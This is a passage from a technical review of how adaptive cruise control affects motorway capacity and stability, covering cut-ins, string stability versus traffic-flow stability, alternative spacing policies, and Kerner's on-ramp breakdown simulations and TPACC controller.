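Lyu and colleagues used their recordings to estimate the flow of mixed traffic that a road could carry at three speeds. They used the fitted model to calculate the steady headway for each pairing of follower and leader, then averaged the headways for different shares and arrangements of automated cars.

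At 10 m/s, automated cars kept longer gaps than human drivers, so fully automated traffic had a lower flow than fully human traffic. Mixed traffic had an even lower flow because many automated cars were following human drivers, behind whom they kept especially long gaps. Clustering the automated cars recovered some of the lost flow.

At 20 and 30 m/s the pattern reversed. Automated cars kept shorter gaps than human drivers, and flow rose with their share. Clustering generally raised flow further when automated and human-driven cars were both common.

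The measurements by Li and colleagues support the same conclusion. At their shortest settings, most production ACC cars had shorter time gaps than human drivers but larger fixed distances, which increases road capacity at high speed and reduces it at low speed. However, the two data sets overlap, since both include recordings from the European OpenACC tests.

As with the stability results, differences between the roads in the recordings may explain part of the reversal. Comparing the two kinds of car on the same roads at the same times would be more convincing.

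In a second set of simulations, Lyu and colleagues put the cars on a ring road and varied the density. A higher share of automated cars did not clearly raise the peak flow with driving settings generated for 10 m/s, but mixes with many automated cars reached higher peaks with settings generated for 20 or 30 m/s. At densities past the peak, flow fell more sharply when automated cars were numerous and clustered. In all three cases, fully automated traffic had the lowest flow once the road was congested.

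From this they conclude that today's automated cars fail to add capacity in the slow, congested traffic where drivers most need it. The conclusion fits the steady headways at 10 m/s. The ring supports it less than it seems to, because each car kept the settings generated for its initial speed. In the 20 and 30 m/s cases, the flow in slow traffic therefore depends on how well settings generated for faster driving work at low speeds.

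Lyu and colleagues also argue against lengthening the gap further to cure instability, because that would lower capacity without necessarily removing the amplification. They say a better response to the leader's changes of speed could reduce amplification at the same gap. The linear model partly supports this. A designer can raise K2 without losing capacity, but lag and delay eventually make higher gains harmful.

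### Do long gaps invite cut-ins?

All these calculations assume that a car can keep the gap its driver selects, but on a busy motorway a driver in the next lane may move into a 60-metre gap. If this happens often, a long gap setting might produce neither the smooth following expected from the stability condition nor the low flow predicted by the formula.

Suppose an ACC car is following at 30 m/s with a time gap of 2.0 seconds, or 60 metres, and a car 5 metres long moves into the middle of the gap. This leaves 27.5 metres in front of the ACC car, a time gap of about 0.9 seconds. The ACC car must drop back by 32.5 metres to restore the 60-metre gap, which takes about 16 seconds if it drives 2 m/s slower than the new car. The cars behind must drop back as well.

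After a cut-in, the lane briefly holds more cars than the selected gap would allow, so the formula can understate the flow. The ACC car then slows to reopen the gap, which ends the gain. Each cut-in therefore starts a new slowdown, however well the platoon damps disturbances from its leader.

Li and colleagues avoided the longest setting because other drivers cut in, which is some direct evidence that long gaps attract cut-ins. But in the Dutch road test, drivers cut into the line even at the shortest setting. Neither test measured how the number of cut-ins changes with the gap, which anyone choosing a setting for a whole fleet would need to know.

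Larger data sets do not yet supply the missing evidence. Chung and colleagues extracted 7,636 lane changes from recordings by Waymo's self-driving cars and classed the drivers involved as "cooperative" or "defective" based on how they moved. Automated cars were more often cooperative than human drivers, both when changing lanes and when another car moved in ahead of them. A car that readily makes room may attract more cut-ins, but the study did not test this. Because the recordings have known inaccuracies, Chung and colleagues present the study mainly as a demonstration of method. They included only events with average speeds below 25 m/s, to represent urban roads.

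In a field test with 18 participants, human drivers accepted smaller gaps with automated cars than with human-driven ones. Another experiment found that drivers followed automated cars differently only when they could recognise the cars by sight. A Waymo car has conspicuous sensors, but an ordinary car using ACC looks like any other. Other drivers can react to the length of its gap but have little way of knowing that a computer is controlling it.

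## String stability and traffic-flow stability

The string-stability condition assumes that no car enters or leaves the line. It therefore does not cover cars that cut into a lane or join it from a ramp, adding to the traffic the lane must carry. Darbha and Rajagopal (1998), in *Intelligent Cruise Control Systems And Traffic Flow Stability*, argued that such entries call for a separate property, traffic-flow stability, and that ACC cars with a constant time gap lack this property however good their controllers are. Darbha has also published as Swaroop, the name on the earlier definition of string stability.

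Their claim started a dispute that lasted several years. Much of it turned out to be about what "stable" means and what happens at the two ends of the modelled road.

### Two definitions

Let e_j(t) be the error in car j's distance at time t, and e_j′(t) its rate of change. A string is stable, in Darbha and Rajagopal's definition, if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that

if |e_j(0)| < δ and |e_j′(0)| < δ for every j, then |e_j(t)| < ε and |e_j′(t)| < ε for every j and every t ≥ 0

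This is the bounded-error version of string stability described earlier: errors that start small enough stay small, however long the string.

The definition of traffic-flow stability concerns places on the road. Let ρ_p(x, t) and v_p(x, t) be the departures of density and speed from their undisturbed values at point x, and consider the road upstream of some point x_u. The flow is stable if

- for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that departures that start below δ stay below ε, at every x ≤ x_u and every t ≥ 0;
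- the largest departure anywhere in x ≤ x_u tends to zero as t grows.

So if a few cars join the lane, traffic upstream must eventually go back to the speed and spacing it had before.

A string can meet the first definition while its traffic gets steadily worse. Suppose ACC cars with a time gap of 1.35 seconds, each needing 8 metres for its length and standstill distance, all slow from 25 to 15 m/s and settle at exactly the distance the policy requires. Every spacing error is then zero, but the flow has dropped from about 2,160 to 1,910 cars per hour. If cars keep arriving at 2,160 an hour, the number on that stretch of road grows by over 240 an hour. Darbha and Rajagopal compare this to a market in which all prices collapse but keep their ratios to one another. They regard string stability as necessary but not sufficient for traffic-flow stability.

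### The density wave behind a constant time gap

To separate the two properties, Darbha and Rajagopal assume an ideal controller that always holds exactly the distance the policy asks for. String stability is then automatic, and only the spacing policy matters. Solving the earlier density formula, ρ = 1/(L + A + vτ), for speed and multiplying by density gives the flow, with L again the car length and A the standstill distance:

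q = ρv = (1 − ρ(L + A))/τ

Flow falls in a straight line as density rises, with slope −(L + A)/τ. The remaining ingredient is conservation: the density of a short stretch changes only by the difference between the cars entering and the cars leaving, or

∂ρ/∂t + ∂q/∂x = 0

Putting the flow into this equation leaves

∂ρ/∂t − ((L + A)/τ)·∂ρ/∂x = 0

Its solutions are density profiles of any shape that move upstream at (L + A)/τ without changing. For L = 5 metres, A = 3 metres and τ = 1.35 seconds, the speed is 5.9 m/s, or 21 km/h. A patch of dense traffic would reach drivers 10 km upstream after 28 minutes with its density unchanged.

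The formula reflects how a change of speed passes from one car to the next, which takes about τ seconds. In that time the cars drive forward vτ metres, while the change moves back relative to them by one car's spacing, L + A + vτ. The change therefore moves a net L + A metres upstream per car.

On an emptier road, where cars cruise at their set speed, extra density travels forward with them. Darbha and Rajagopal accept this because the added cars contribute to throughput. They object to the upstream wave that a constant time gap produces whenever cars are following one another. They acknowledge that this wave does not grow and that it is stable in the usual mathematical sense, since a small disturbance stays small, but they consider it unacceptable because every driver upstream will eventually feel it.

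They also simulated a 1 km lane of ACC cars with a 1-second time gap, travelling at 30 m/s, with an on-ramp 350 metres before the end. When eight cars joined within 160 seconds, the number of cars in the section rose from about 25 to 35, and kept rising after the last one joined. When cars joined steadily at 180 an hour, the number rose faster. In both runs, cars at the upstream end stopped.

These runs are weaker evidence than they seem because the main lane was already carrying 2,700 cars per hour, the most the policy allows at 30 m/s, so any extra car put the lane over its limit. In addition, a car with no other car ahead of it in the section kept its current speed, so cars never regained the speed they lost near the exit. That rule probably explains much of the build-up after the eight cars had joined.

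### How the choice of model changes the verdict

Li and Shrivastava (2002), in *Traffic flow stability induced by constant time headway policy*, replied that whether the traffic is found to be stable depends on how the modeller translates the ACC policy from individual cars to a stream of traffic. They modelled the constant time gap on a circular road car by car, with the road divided into sections, and as a continuous stream. The three models can give different stability results unless the modeller makes the same choice in each about whether the controller takes its information from the car's own location, from downstream or from upstream. Li and Shrivastava call this choice biasing. They argue for downstream biasing because an ACC sensor faces forward, and with it disturbances on the circular road die out exponentially in all three models.

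The model with sections shows why this matters. Write w for (L + A)/τ and D for the length of a section, and number the sections in the direction of travel. If the flow out of each section depends on that section's own density, conservation gives

dρ_i/dt = (w/D)(ρ_i − ρ_{i−1})

and a section that is denser than the one behind it keeps getting denser. If the flow depends on the density of the section ahead, the result is

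dρ_i/dt = (w/D)(ρ_{i+1} − ρ_i)

and each section's density moves towards that of the next one, so differences fade. The cars and the spacing policy are the same in both equations.

Darbha and Rajagopal found that disturbances grew when they divided the road into sections, and argued that the division did not cause the growth. But in their continuous model the wave stays the same size, so the growth must come from how the sections are connected in the divided model and from its boundary conditions at the ends of the road.

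The car-by-car calculation partly supports Li and Shrivastava. Both sides of the dispute commonly use a control law with K2 = 1/τ, which reduces the transfer function to 1/(τs + 1) for any value of K1. Its magnitude is below 1 at every frequency except zero, so each car damps every oscillation a little. With a time gap of 1.35 seconds, 100 such cars reduce a one-minute oscillation to 37% of its original size, but a ten-minute oscillation only to 99%. For slow rush-hour oscillations, there is therefore little practical difference between saying that an oscillation dies out and saying that it keeps its size.

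Continuous models miss this damping because it comes from reacting to a car one spacing ahead, and a continuous stream has no such spacing. A recent model also misses it. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Traffic Wave of Linear Adaptive Cruise Control*, point out that the simple wave equation above gives the same wave for all ACC cars with the same spacing policy, whatever their gains, so they build the linear control law into a continuous model with a second equation, for speed. In that model, small and slow disturbances decay only if K2τ is greater than 1. The narrowly string-stable platoon from the ten-car example has a K2τ of 0.78, so slow waves would grow in the continuous model even though the platoon damps them car by car.

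### Added cars and slack in the lane

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Darbha and Rajagopal require traffic to recover, so a wave that persists without growing fails their test. Li and Shrivastava's result for the circular road concerns a fixed number of cars whose spacing has become uneven, so it cannot show what happens when cars join a motorway.

String stability does not remove the delay caused by an extra car entering the lane. If everyone is already at the desired distance, each car behind the new one must drop back by one full spacing. At 25 m/s with a 1.35-second gap, that is about 42 metres, or 1.7 seconds of delay. A string-stable platoon spreads this loss over a longer and gentler slowdown, but every car still loses the same distance. Ten such arrivals delay everyone behind them by 17 seconds. The delay stops spreading only where the wave reaches a gap longer than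 the cars need.

In *Adaptive Cruise Control System Design And Its Impact on Traffic Flow*, Rajamani, Levinson and colleagues (2005) checked both proofs and found them correct. The results differed because the proofs used different boundary conditions, the rules for cars entering and leaving the modelled road. Darbha and Rajagopal let cars arrive at a constant rate however crowded the road was. Li and Shrivastava also found stability on an open road, provided that entry and exit follow the downstream rule, under which fewer cars enter as the first section fills up. Cars that cannot enter have to wait, so a road could count as stable while a queue grows at its entrance. Rajamani and colleagues criticise the exit rule instead, because it tends to let fewer cars out of the last section than come in.

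In Rajamani and colleagues' own simulations, the result depended on demand. ACC cars with a 1-second time gap entered a lane at 65 mph and at the highest flow the spacing policy allows, about 3,070 cars per hour. A ramp flow of 288 cars per hour (0.08 per second) eventually stopped all the traffic upstream. The longer the road beyond the ramp, the smaller the ramp flow needed to do this. When cars could join only during lulls on the main road, traffic kept moving even with a ramp flow that would otherwise have stopped it. The team therefore recommends ramp meters, signals that control when cars may join, for motorways full of such ACC cars.

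A similar threshold appears on a closed ring. *Vehicle Following On A Ring Road Under Safety Constraints* (Pooladsanj, Savla and Ioannou, 2021) shows that below a critical number of cars, all of them reach the maximum speed, and they can form platoons of many different sizes. With a 1.35-second gap and a top speed of 30 m/s, a 1 km ring has room for 20 cars at that speed, and adding one more makes them all slow down.

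The "instability" of the constant time gap is mostly a lack of spare capacity. Once the cars are following one another, the lane is already past the density at which flow is highest, and if they slow down to admit more cars, the flow falls further.

### A gap that grows with the square of speed

A different spacing policy can change this. If the desired distance shrinks fast enough as cars slow down, a slower lane carries more cars per hour, the slope of the flow-density line becomes positive, and disturbances move downstream. Zhou and Peng searched for such a policy by computer, maximising capacity within limits on how sharply the cars would have to react. With distance in metres and speed in m/s, the result was

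R = 3 + 0.0019v + 0.0448v²

The flow rises with density up to 62.4 cars per kilometre. For a constant time gap with the same capacity of about 3,000 cars per hour, the limit is 27.8, the density at which the cars begin to follow one another. The constant gap in that comparison is 0.93 seconds, which is very short. Zhou and Peng also plot the quadratic policy beside a gap of 1.35 seconds, and the formulas give these flows for cars 5 metres long:

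| Speed | Constant gap, 0.93 s | Constant gap, 1.35 s | Quadratic policy | Time gap under the quadratic policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 3,008 | 2,227 | 2,232 | 1.45 s |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 2,880 | 2,156 | 2,497 | 1.24 s |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 2,707 | 2,057 | 2,774 | 1.05 s |
| 13.4 m/s (48 km/h) | 2,358 | 1,849 | 3,002 | 0.83 s |

The quadratic policy reaches its maximum flow at 48 km/h. At that speed a 10 km trip takes 12.5 minutes, while cars with the 0.93-second gap could sustain the same flow at 108 km/h and finish the trip in 5.6 minutes. By this comparison, stable flow more than doubles the travel time.

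The comparison with 1.35 seconds is fairer to the quadratic policy. Zhou and Peng give their simulated cars an actuator lag of 0.8 seconds, and without acceleration feedback such cars would need a constant gap of at least 1.6 seconds to be string stable. Compared with the 1.35-second gap, the quadratic policy carries no less traffic at 108 km/h and can carry about a third more when cars slow down. If a lane carries 2,497 cars per hour at 90 km/h and 200 more per hour join at a ramp, traffic beyond the ramp settles at about 77 km/h and traffic before it can stay at 90, so drivers lose some time but no queue has to form.

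Zhou and Peng tested the quadratic policy in a merging simulation, in which one car joined from a ramp for every four on the main lane. With this policy, cars slowed from 25 m/s but none stopped. With a constant time gap, traffic built up before the ramp, and simulated human drivers came to a standstill. Zhou and Peng do not state the constant gap they used, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the shape of the policy and how much from the following distances.

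Zhou and Peng's result for human drivers fits the field data they used, in which all 107 drivers kept a following distance that rose less steeply at higher speeds, the reverse of the quadratic policy. They conclude that an ACC system designed to feel natural would have even worse flow stability than one with a constant time gap.

### Limits of variable gaps

No spacing policy keeps the slope of the flow-density curve positive at every density, so a designer can only choose the density at which flow begins to fall. Swaroop and Huandra (1999) prove this in *Intelligent Cruise Control System Design Based on a Traffic Flow Specification*. Flow is zero both on an empty road and on a road of stationary cars, so it must rise and then fall in between.

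If flow starts to fall at a higher density, it then falls more steeply as density rises, and the steepness of that fall is the speed at which waves travel upstream. Swaroop and Huandra warn that such fast waves could lead to collisions. Among cars travelling at 5 m/s, a wave would move upstream at about 55 km/h under the quadratic policy, compared with 21 km/h under a constant time gap of 1.35 seconds.

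String stability also becomes harder to achieve at low speed. In the linear analysis, the relevant time gap is the increase in desired following distance for each extra m/s of speed. Under the quadratic policy, it falls from 2.7 seconds at 30 m/s to 0.45 seconds at 5 m/s. Zhou and Peng rely on acceleration feedback to keep the string stable. If feedback can at most halve the minimum time gap, as Vegamoor and colleagues argue, cars with a lag of 0.8 seconds would lose string stability below about 32 km/h.

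Rajamani and colleagues favour another variable gap, adapted from the work of Swaroop and Huandra. The desired distance between the fronts of successive cars is

S = 1/(ρ_m(1 − v/v_f))

where ρ_m is the density of stationary traffic and v_f is the speed at which the desired distance becomes infinite. The flow peaks at half of v_f. They prove that wherever the slope is positive, traffic is stable under all the boundary conditions in the dispute, although the proof assumes that the flow out of a section depends mostly on that section's own density. That is the opposite of Li and Shrivastava's choice. Rajamani and colleagues defend it for uncongested traffic by pointing to earlier models that researchers had checked against road data.

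Their parameters are hard to accept as a practical design. With ρ_m at one car per 5 metres and v_f at 65 mph, the peak flow would be about 5,230 cars per hour, at 52 km/h. The desired distance at that speed is 10 metres from front to front, so a car 5 metres long has only 5 metres of clear road ahead, a time gap of about a third of a second. At high speeds, by contrast, Zhou and Peng object that policies of this family require unreasonably long distances, which would invite cut-ins and discourage drivers from using the system.

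Rajamani and colleagues acknowledge that their policy reduces safety to improve flow. To compensate, they make the desired distance also depend on the difference in speed, so that a car closing in on a slower one behaves more cautiously. In steady traffic that difference is zero, so this adjustment does not affect the flow.

*Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (Makridis, 2024) instead proposes varying the gap to maintain string stability. The car keeps a minimum time gap in steady following to preserve capacity, and when traffic is disturbed, it departs from that gap only as far as string stability requires. If the minimum is the same at every speed, the steady flow still falls as density rises. A lane of these cars could carry more traffic and damp its waves, but once full it would have no more room for a joining car than any other lane with a constant time gap.

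## How one string-stable car can trigger congestion at an on-ramp

A car that joins a full lane delays everyone behind it and almost immediately cuts the gap in front of the car directly behind it by about half. Kerner argues that how this following car reacts can determine whether traffic at the ramp keeps flowing or forms a queue, and that a string-stable ACC car tends to react badly. Kerner's 2020 review presents the argument most fully, using simulations in which only 2% of the cars have ACC.

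### The three traffic phases

Kerner's explanation depends on three-phase traffic theory, which divides traffic into free flow, synchronized flow and wide moving jams. Synchronized flow is Kerner's name for any congestion that isn't a wide moving jam, such as the queue behind a busy ramp. Cars in it are slow but usually moving. According to Kerner, every breakdown that researchers have measured at a bottleneck is a change from free flow to synchronized flow. Wide moving jams can form later, inside the synchronized flow.

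Merging cars repeatedly cause dips in speed at an on-ramp, and the size of these dips varies at random. When free flow is metastable, a dip above a critical size turns the traffic around the ramp into synchronized flow, which then persists. Anything that makes the dips larger therefore raises the probability of breakdown, even if the flow rate stays the same.

In a 2023 simulation by Kerner, each lane of a two-lane road carried 2,571 cars per hour, all of them automated and string stable, and an on-ramp added another 720 per hour. Traffic flowed freely until Kerner raised the ramp flow by 180 cars per hour for two minutes, which added six cars. Congestion formed at the ramp and remained after the ramp flow returned to 720, so the road could be free or congested at the same flow.

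Kerner explains the two states by two competing behaviours, speed adaptation and over-acceleration. In speed adaptation, drivers who catch up with a slower car and cannot pass slow to its speed. In over-acceleration, they eventually find a chance to speed up again, for instance by changing lanes. Free flow persists if they find that chance soon enough. The theory's central assumption is that the average wait for it jumps when free flow turns into synchronized flow, because the cars are suddenly much closer together. In the 2023 simulation, the average interval between changes into the faster lane rose from 9.8 to 21.4 seconds.

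Drivers on a single lane cannot escape slow traffic by passing, so the model's rules for driver behaviour have to provide another way. *Microscopic Theory of Traffic Flow Instability Governing Traffic Breakdown at Highway Bottlenecks* (Kerner, 2015) uses a random rule for this. Each second, a driver who is following at a moderate distance and is already at least as fast as the car ahead has a 7% chance of speeding up at speeds up to 76 km/h, and a 15% chance above 92 km/h. Both slow and fast traffic therefore tend to persist.

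This is a different process from string instability. *Microscopic features of the effect of vehicle overacceleration on traffic flow* (Kerner and Klenov, 2025) groups string instability with an explanation of traffic jams that dates from the 1950s, in which each driver brakes late and too hard, and ends up slower than the car ahead. In three-phase theory, traffic can break down without anyone braking too hard, if drivers slow down to match a drop in speed ahead and then take too long to speed up again. A car that never amplifies its leader's speed changes could therefore start a breakdown if something else makes it slow down sharply. Other researchers dispute the theory, including its model of human drivers.

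### Two cars in a hundred

The single-lane road in the 2020 review has a speed limit of 108 km/h and a 300-metre merging area at the ramp. The main road carries 2,000 cars per hour, and Kerner varies the flow from the ramp. The ACC cars have K1 = 0.3, K2 = 0.6 and a time gap of 1.3 seconds, the same settings as the narrowly string-stable platoon in the ten-car example. They make up 2% of the traffic, so nearly every ACC car has human drivers directly ahead and behind. Kerner calculates the breakdown probability at each total flow from 40 runs of 30 simulated minutes each.

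| Total flow, cars per hour | No ACC cars | 2% ACC cars |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns begin to occur | 2,290 | 2,265 |
| Every run breaks down | 2,360 | 2,330 |

At 2,280 cars per hour, traffic without ACC never broke down, while traffic with 2% ACC sometimes did. In this model, the ACC cars therefore lower the flow at which traffic breaks down, but only by 25 to 30 cars per hour, or a little over 1%. That would matter on a road that runs very close to its limit every day, and hardly at all on other roads.

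The thresholds are also less exact than they look. Even if the true probability of breakdown at some flow were 7%, all 40 runs would avoid breakdown about 5% of the time. Each run has only about three merges in front of an ACC car, because about 140 cars join from the ramp in half an hour (280 per hour) and each has a 2% chance of ending up in front of one. Still, the shift appears at both ends of the range and is larger with more ACC cars, so it is probably not due to chance.

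### The first seconds after a merge

Kerner traces one of these merges car by car. A human driver comes off the ramp and enters the lane between another human driver and an ACC car.

At 2,000 cars per hour and 30 m/s, the fronts of successive cars are 54 metres apart on average. Kerner's cars are 7.5 metres long, which leaves a gap of 46.5 metres between them. If another car enters in the middle of that gap, the ACC car has 19.5 metres in front of it, half its desired distance of 39 metres. With K1 = 0.3, the distance term of the control law alone gives an acceleration of −5.9 m/s² for this 19.5-metre shortfall.

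In the merge Kerner shows, the distance term reaches about −5.2 m/s², which corresponds to a shortfall of 17 metres. The model limits ordinary ACC braking to 3 m/s², so the car brakes at that limit.

The speed term could in principle offset this, but it acts too late. The merging car enters at the speed of the traffic, so the speed term is initially zero. It grows only as the ACC car slows and its new leader pulls away. With K2 = 0.6, the leader would have to be almost 9 m/s faster to cancel a distance term of −5.2 m/s². By the time the two terms balance, the ACC car has already slowed considerably. If the merging car holds a steady 30 m/s and the shortfall is 19.5 metres, the control law slows the ACC car to about 26 m/s within roughly two seconds.

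The simulated human drivers barely react to the same merge. When a car cuts in close ahead, a safety rule limits them to a speed from which they could still stop if that car braked to a halt. Two cars travelling at the same speed need similar distances to stop, so even a short gap requires little braking. For a driver at 30 m/s with 19.5 metres of clear road, the formula gives a safe speed of 29.65 m/s. Without the model's random variation, the driver slows by about a third of a metre per second and lets the gap reopen over the next minute or so. The ACC car slows by more than ten times as much.

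### Why string stability does not limit this drop

In this example the new leader's speed does not change at all, so the transfer function predicts no response. The ACC car slows because it starts from the wrong distance. If the leader's speed is steady, the equation for the follower's departure u from that speed becomes

u″ + (K2 + K1τ)u′ + K1u = 0, starting from u = 0 and u′ = −K1D

where D is the shortfall in distance just after the merge. The string-stability condition does not contain D. In their 2026 model of waves among ACC cars, Li and colleagues likewise treat the cut-in separately. They simulate a car that cuts in and leaves 10 metres to its leader, and they apply their formula for the speed of the resulting wave only once the cut-in is complete.

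String stability does limit the effects of a disturbance at the ramp if the cars behind also have ACC. Kerner (2017), in *Physics of Autonomous Driving based on Three-Phase Traffic Theory*, simulated a road on which every car had ACC, at a total flow of about 2,323 cars per hour, the most that a 1.3-second gap allows. With K2 = 0.6, merging cars caused large dips in speed near the ramp, but traffic kept flowing freely. With K2 = 0.3, which fails the string-stability condition, moving jams formed upstream.

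When only 2% of cars have ACC, the car behind an ACC car almost certainly has a human driver, who may not damp a dip in speed. In Kerner's account, the dip can cause congestion even if human drivers do not amplify it. They slow to the ACC car's speed and close up while more cars merge from the ramp into the slower, denser traffic. If the dip is larger than the critical size, the drivers do not recover their speed in time and synchronized flow forms at the ramp.

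### Matching speed and ignoring distance

Kerner's proposed remedy is a controller called TPACC, short for three-traffic-phase ACC. It has no fixed time gap. Within a certain range of distances, it responds only to the difference in speed:

a = K(v_leader − v), when the distance is between a safe minimum and an upper limit

This range is called the indifference zone. In the main simulations, K is 0.6 and the zone covers time gaps from 1.0 to 1.4 seconds, or 30 to 42 metres at 30 m/s. Beyond the upper limit, the car follows the ordinary ACC law with a time gap of 1.3 seconds. Below the safe minimum, it follows the same safety rule as the simulated human drivers. Kerner bases the design on traffic measurements and interprets them as showing that drivers match the speed of the car ahead and accept any distance that seems safe and not too long, rather than trying to hold a fixed time gap.

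Inside the zone, TPACC is string stable for any positive K. With no distance term, its transfer function is K/(s + K), whose magnitude is below 1 at every frequency except zero. But the distance drifts. If the leader slows by 5 m/s and stays at the new speed, a TPACC car with K = 0.6 ends up 8.3 metres closer to it and does nothing to restore the distance unless it has left the zone. At 20 m/s the zone is 8 metres wide, so a few changes of speed can move the car from one edge to the other.

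In the 2020 simulations, replacing 2% of the human drivers with TPACC cars left both breakdown thresholds unchanged at 2,290 and 2,360 cars per hour. At larger shares, TPACC cars formed small platoons, which reduced the breakdown probability. *Effect of Driver Behavior on Spatiotemporal Congested Traffic Patterns at Highway Bottlenecks* (2010) had made the stronger claim that having some cars of this kind in traffic could prevent both breakdown and moving jams without making the ride less comfortable.

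The finding for 2% is less impressive because the model's rules almost guarantee it. After a close merge, a TPACC car is below its safe minimum distance, so the safety rule decides how hard it brakes. The simulated human drivers use the same rule, so replacing a few of them with TPACC cars changes little about how cars brake after such a merge. Kerner presents this likeness as the purpose of the design and describes TPACC as automated driving that learns from real drivers. The simulation supports that description only to the extent that real drivers react to merging cars as mildly as the simulated ones do.

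Kerner also invented TPACC. Kerner's 2017 paper lists German, European and US patent documents on the idea, the earliest from 2004, and the 2020 review cites several of them. The main comparison of the two controllers therefore comes from someone with a stake in one of them, and an independent replication would be stronger evidence.

In 2025, Kerner and Klenov extended the controller by adding a small extra acceleration, called over-acceleration, whenever the car is above a threshold speed. This is meant to return the car to free flow instead of only matching its leader. In their simulations, stronger over-acceleration raised the maximum flow at which free traffic can persist at a ramp.

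### A blend of the two controllers

ACC and TPACC differ in more than one way, so the 2020 review includes a test meant to isolate the cause. Kerner defines a controller whose acceleration at short distances is a weighted average of the accelerations given by the two laws, with weight p on ACC. The car is pure TPACC at p = 0 and pure ACC at p = 1.

Kerner tested p at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The average drop in speed after a merge grew almost linearly with p. The hardest braking also increased, reaching the limit of 3 m/s² near p = 1. At the same flow, the breakdown probability was higher for larger p. Kerner found the same pattern with time gaps of 1.3, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds.

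Both laws have the same speed gain of 0.6, so the weighted average simplifies to

a = p·K1(g − vτ) + K2(v_leader − v)

This is ordinary ACC with K1 multiplied by p. Only the reaction to distance changes at short distances, so the test is good evidence that this reaction causes the drop. It also suggests that giving an ordinary ACC car a smaller K1 could remedy the drop without an indifference zone.

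Reducing K1 alone would make the car string-unstable. At p = 0.25 the effective K1 is 0.075, and with a time gap of 1.3 seconds the condition then requires a K2 of at least 0.72, more than the 0.6 that Kerner uses. The designer can compensate by raising K2. An ACC car with K1 = 0.06 and K2 = 0.8 meets the condition, and after the merge in the earlier example it would slow by only about 1.1 m/s, compared with 4.1 m/s for Kerner's car. It would also take much longer to restore the distance, which leaves less margin if the merging car brakes. Wang and colleagues also favoured a fairly high K2 and a low K1 in their analysis of actuator lag and sensor delay.

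The danger that Kerner describes therefore applies only to string-stable cars that react strongly to distance. Today's cars may not pose it. The highest K1 that Gunter and colleagues fitted to a production car was about a fifth of Kerner's value, so a shortfall of 19.5 metres would lead to braking of about 1.2 m/s². Those cars failed the string-stability condition chiefly because their K2 was low. If manufacturers raise K1 to improve string stability, they could make the cars react worse to merging traffic.

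### Do longer gaps make breakdown more likely?

A longer time gap makes a platoon more stable, but in the 2020 simulations it made breakdown at the ramp more likely. With 2% ACC cars, the probability of breakdown rose as their time gap increased from 1.3 to 1.5 to 2.0 seconds. Changing the time gaps of TPACC cars over a similar range made no noticeable difference.

Kerner attributes this to larger drops in speed. At a flow of 2,280 cars per hour, the average drop after a merge, taken over 40 runs for each setting, increased with the time gap. The averages include only runs in which traffic did not break down, so they probably exclude the largest drops, and the real trend may be steeper.

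The geometry of a merge supports this explanation. If an ACC car is at its desired distance and another car merges into the middle of the gap, the remaining gap is shorter than desired by half the desired distance plus half a car's length. A longer time gap therefore leaves a larger shortfall. The table applies the control law to this case at 30 m/s, with braking limited to 3 m/s² and the merging car at a steady speed. The last column repeats the earlier flow limits.

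| Time gap | Shortfall after the merge | Drop in speed | Flow limit with only these cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 s | 23 m | 4.9 m/s | 2,323 cars per hour |
| 1.5 s | 26 m | 5.3 m/s | 2,057 cars per hour |
| 2.0 s | 34 m | 6.1 m/s | 1,600 cars per hour |

The last column suggests a second possible cause. Kerner compares the settings at 2,280 cars per hour, which is more than a lane could carry if every car kept a gap of 1.5 or 2.0 seconds. Some of the extra breakdowns might therefore come from the space these cars take up rather than from how they brake.

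Average headways give a rough idea of the size of this effect when only 2% of cars have ACC. At 2,280 cars per hour, the average headway is 1.58 seconds. An ACC car with a 2.0-second gap has a headway of 2.25 seconds, so the other 98% of drivers must follow slightly more closely, as they would at 2,300 cars per hour without ACC. With a 1.5-second gap, the equivalent flow is 2,285 cars per hour.

Kerner's explanation is probably right for the 1.5-second gap, because an increase of 5 cars per hour is too small to explain much. For the 2.0-second gap, the increase of 20 cars per hour is nearly as large as the whole shift in the breakdown threshold that Kerner found at 1.3 seconds. It also raises the flow of human drivers past 2,290 cars per hour, where traffic begins to break down without any ACC cars. Upstream of the ramp, the main road carries 2,000 cars per hour, and a car with a 2.0-second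 gap cannot hold that gap unless the cars behind it bunch up. The bunched cars then reach the ramp with fewer openings for merging cars.

A comparison with TPACC cannot separate the two causes, because a TPACC car with a nominal time gap of 2.0 seconds still accepts any distance down to the safe minimum, so it takes no extra space from other drivers. A better comparison would use a few human drivers who insist on a 2.0-second gap but brake gently, or ACC cars with the same gap and a low K1.

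### The time step and the merging rule

The 2020 simulations advance in one-second steps, and each car's acceleration stays constant during a step. Kerner acknowledges that real ACC systems update at least ten times a second, but argues that the longer step does not affect the conclusions, because the safety rule prevents collisions and ACC and TPACC differ in their control laws.

In the example with a 19.5-metre shortfall, the ACC car slows by 4.1 m/s if it adjusts its braking continuously and by 5.0 m/s if it adjusts only once a second, because it keeps braking hard until the next adjustment, when a faster controller would already have eased off. The one-second time step therefore exaggerates the drop in speed by about a fifth in this case, but does not create it. With these gains, the one-second version of the control law also damps oscillations at every frequency, so the time step does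 not make the cars string unstable. The simulation also leaves out the actuator lag of real cars, which would deepen the drop, so the two simplifications partly offset each other.

Kerner's 2023 simulations used continuous equations of motion, and free flow at the ramp was still metastable. But all the simulated cars were automated, so the simulations do not repeat the test of a single ACC car among human drivers.

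The merging rule matters more. A car on the ramp merges immediately if there is at least one second of clear road both ahead and behind. If not, it may still enter at the midpoint between two cars on the main road, as long as the distance between them exceeds 0.75 seconds of travel plus a car's length. At 30 m/s that minimum is 30 metres, which could leave the car behind with a gap of only 11 metres, or less than 0.4 seconds. The average distance between cars on the main road is 46.5 metres, too short for a full second on each side, so most merges probably happen under the midpoint rule. The merging car appears in the lane within a single time step, so the ACC car cannot slow down in advance.

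The merging rule also gives the merging car the speed of the car ahead of it, even if it must instantly gain up to 10 m/s. Cars on the ramp travel at no more than 22.2 m/s. If one entered 30 m/s traffic at that speed, 19.5 metres ahead of a human driver, the safety rule would require the driver to slow to about 22 m/s at once. The drop in speed would be large whether or not the car behind had ACC. Because the merging rule removes the speed difference, the car behind is suddenly too close to the merging car but travelling at the same speed, which is the situation in which ACC and the simulated human drivers differ most.

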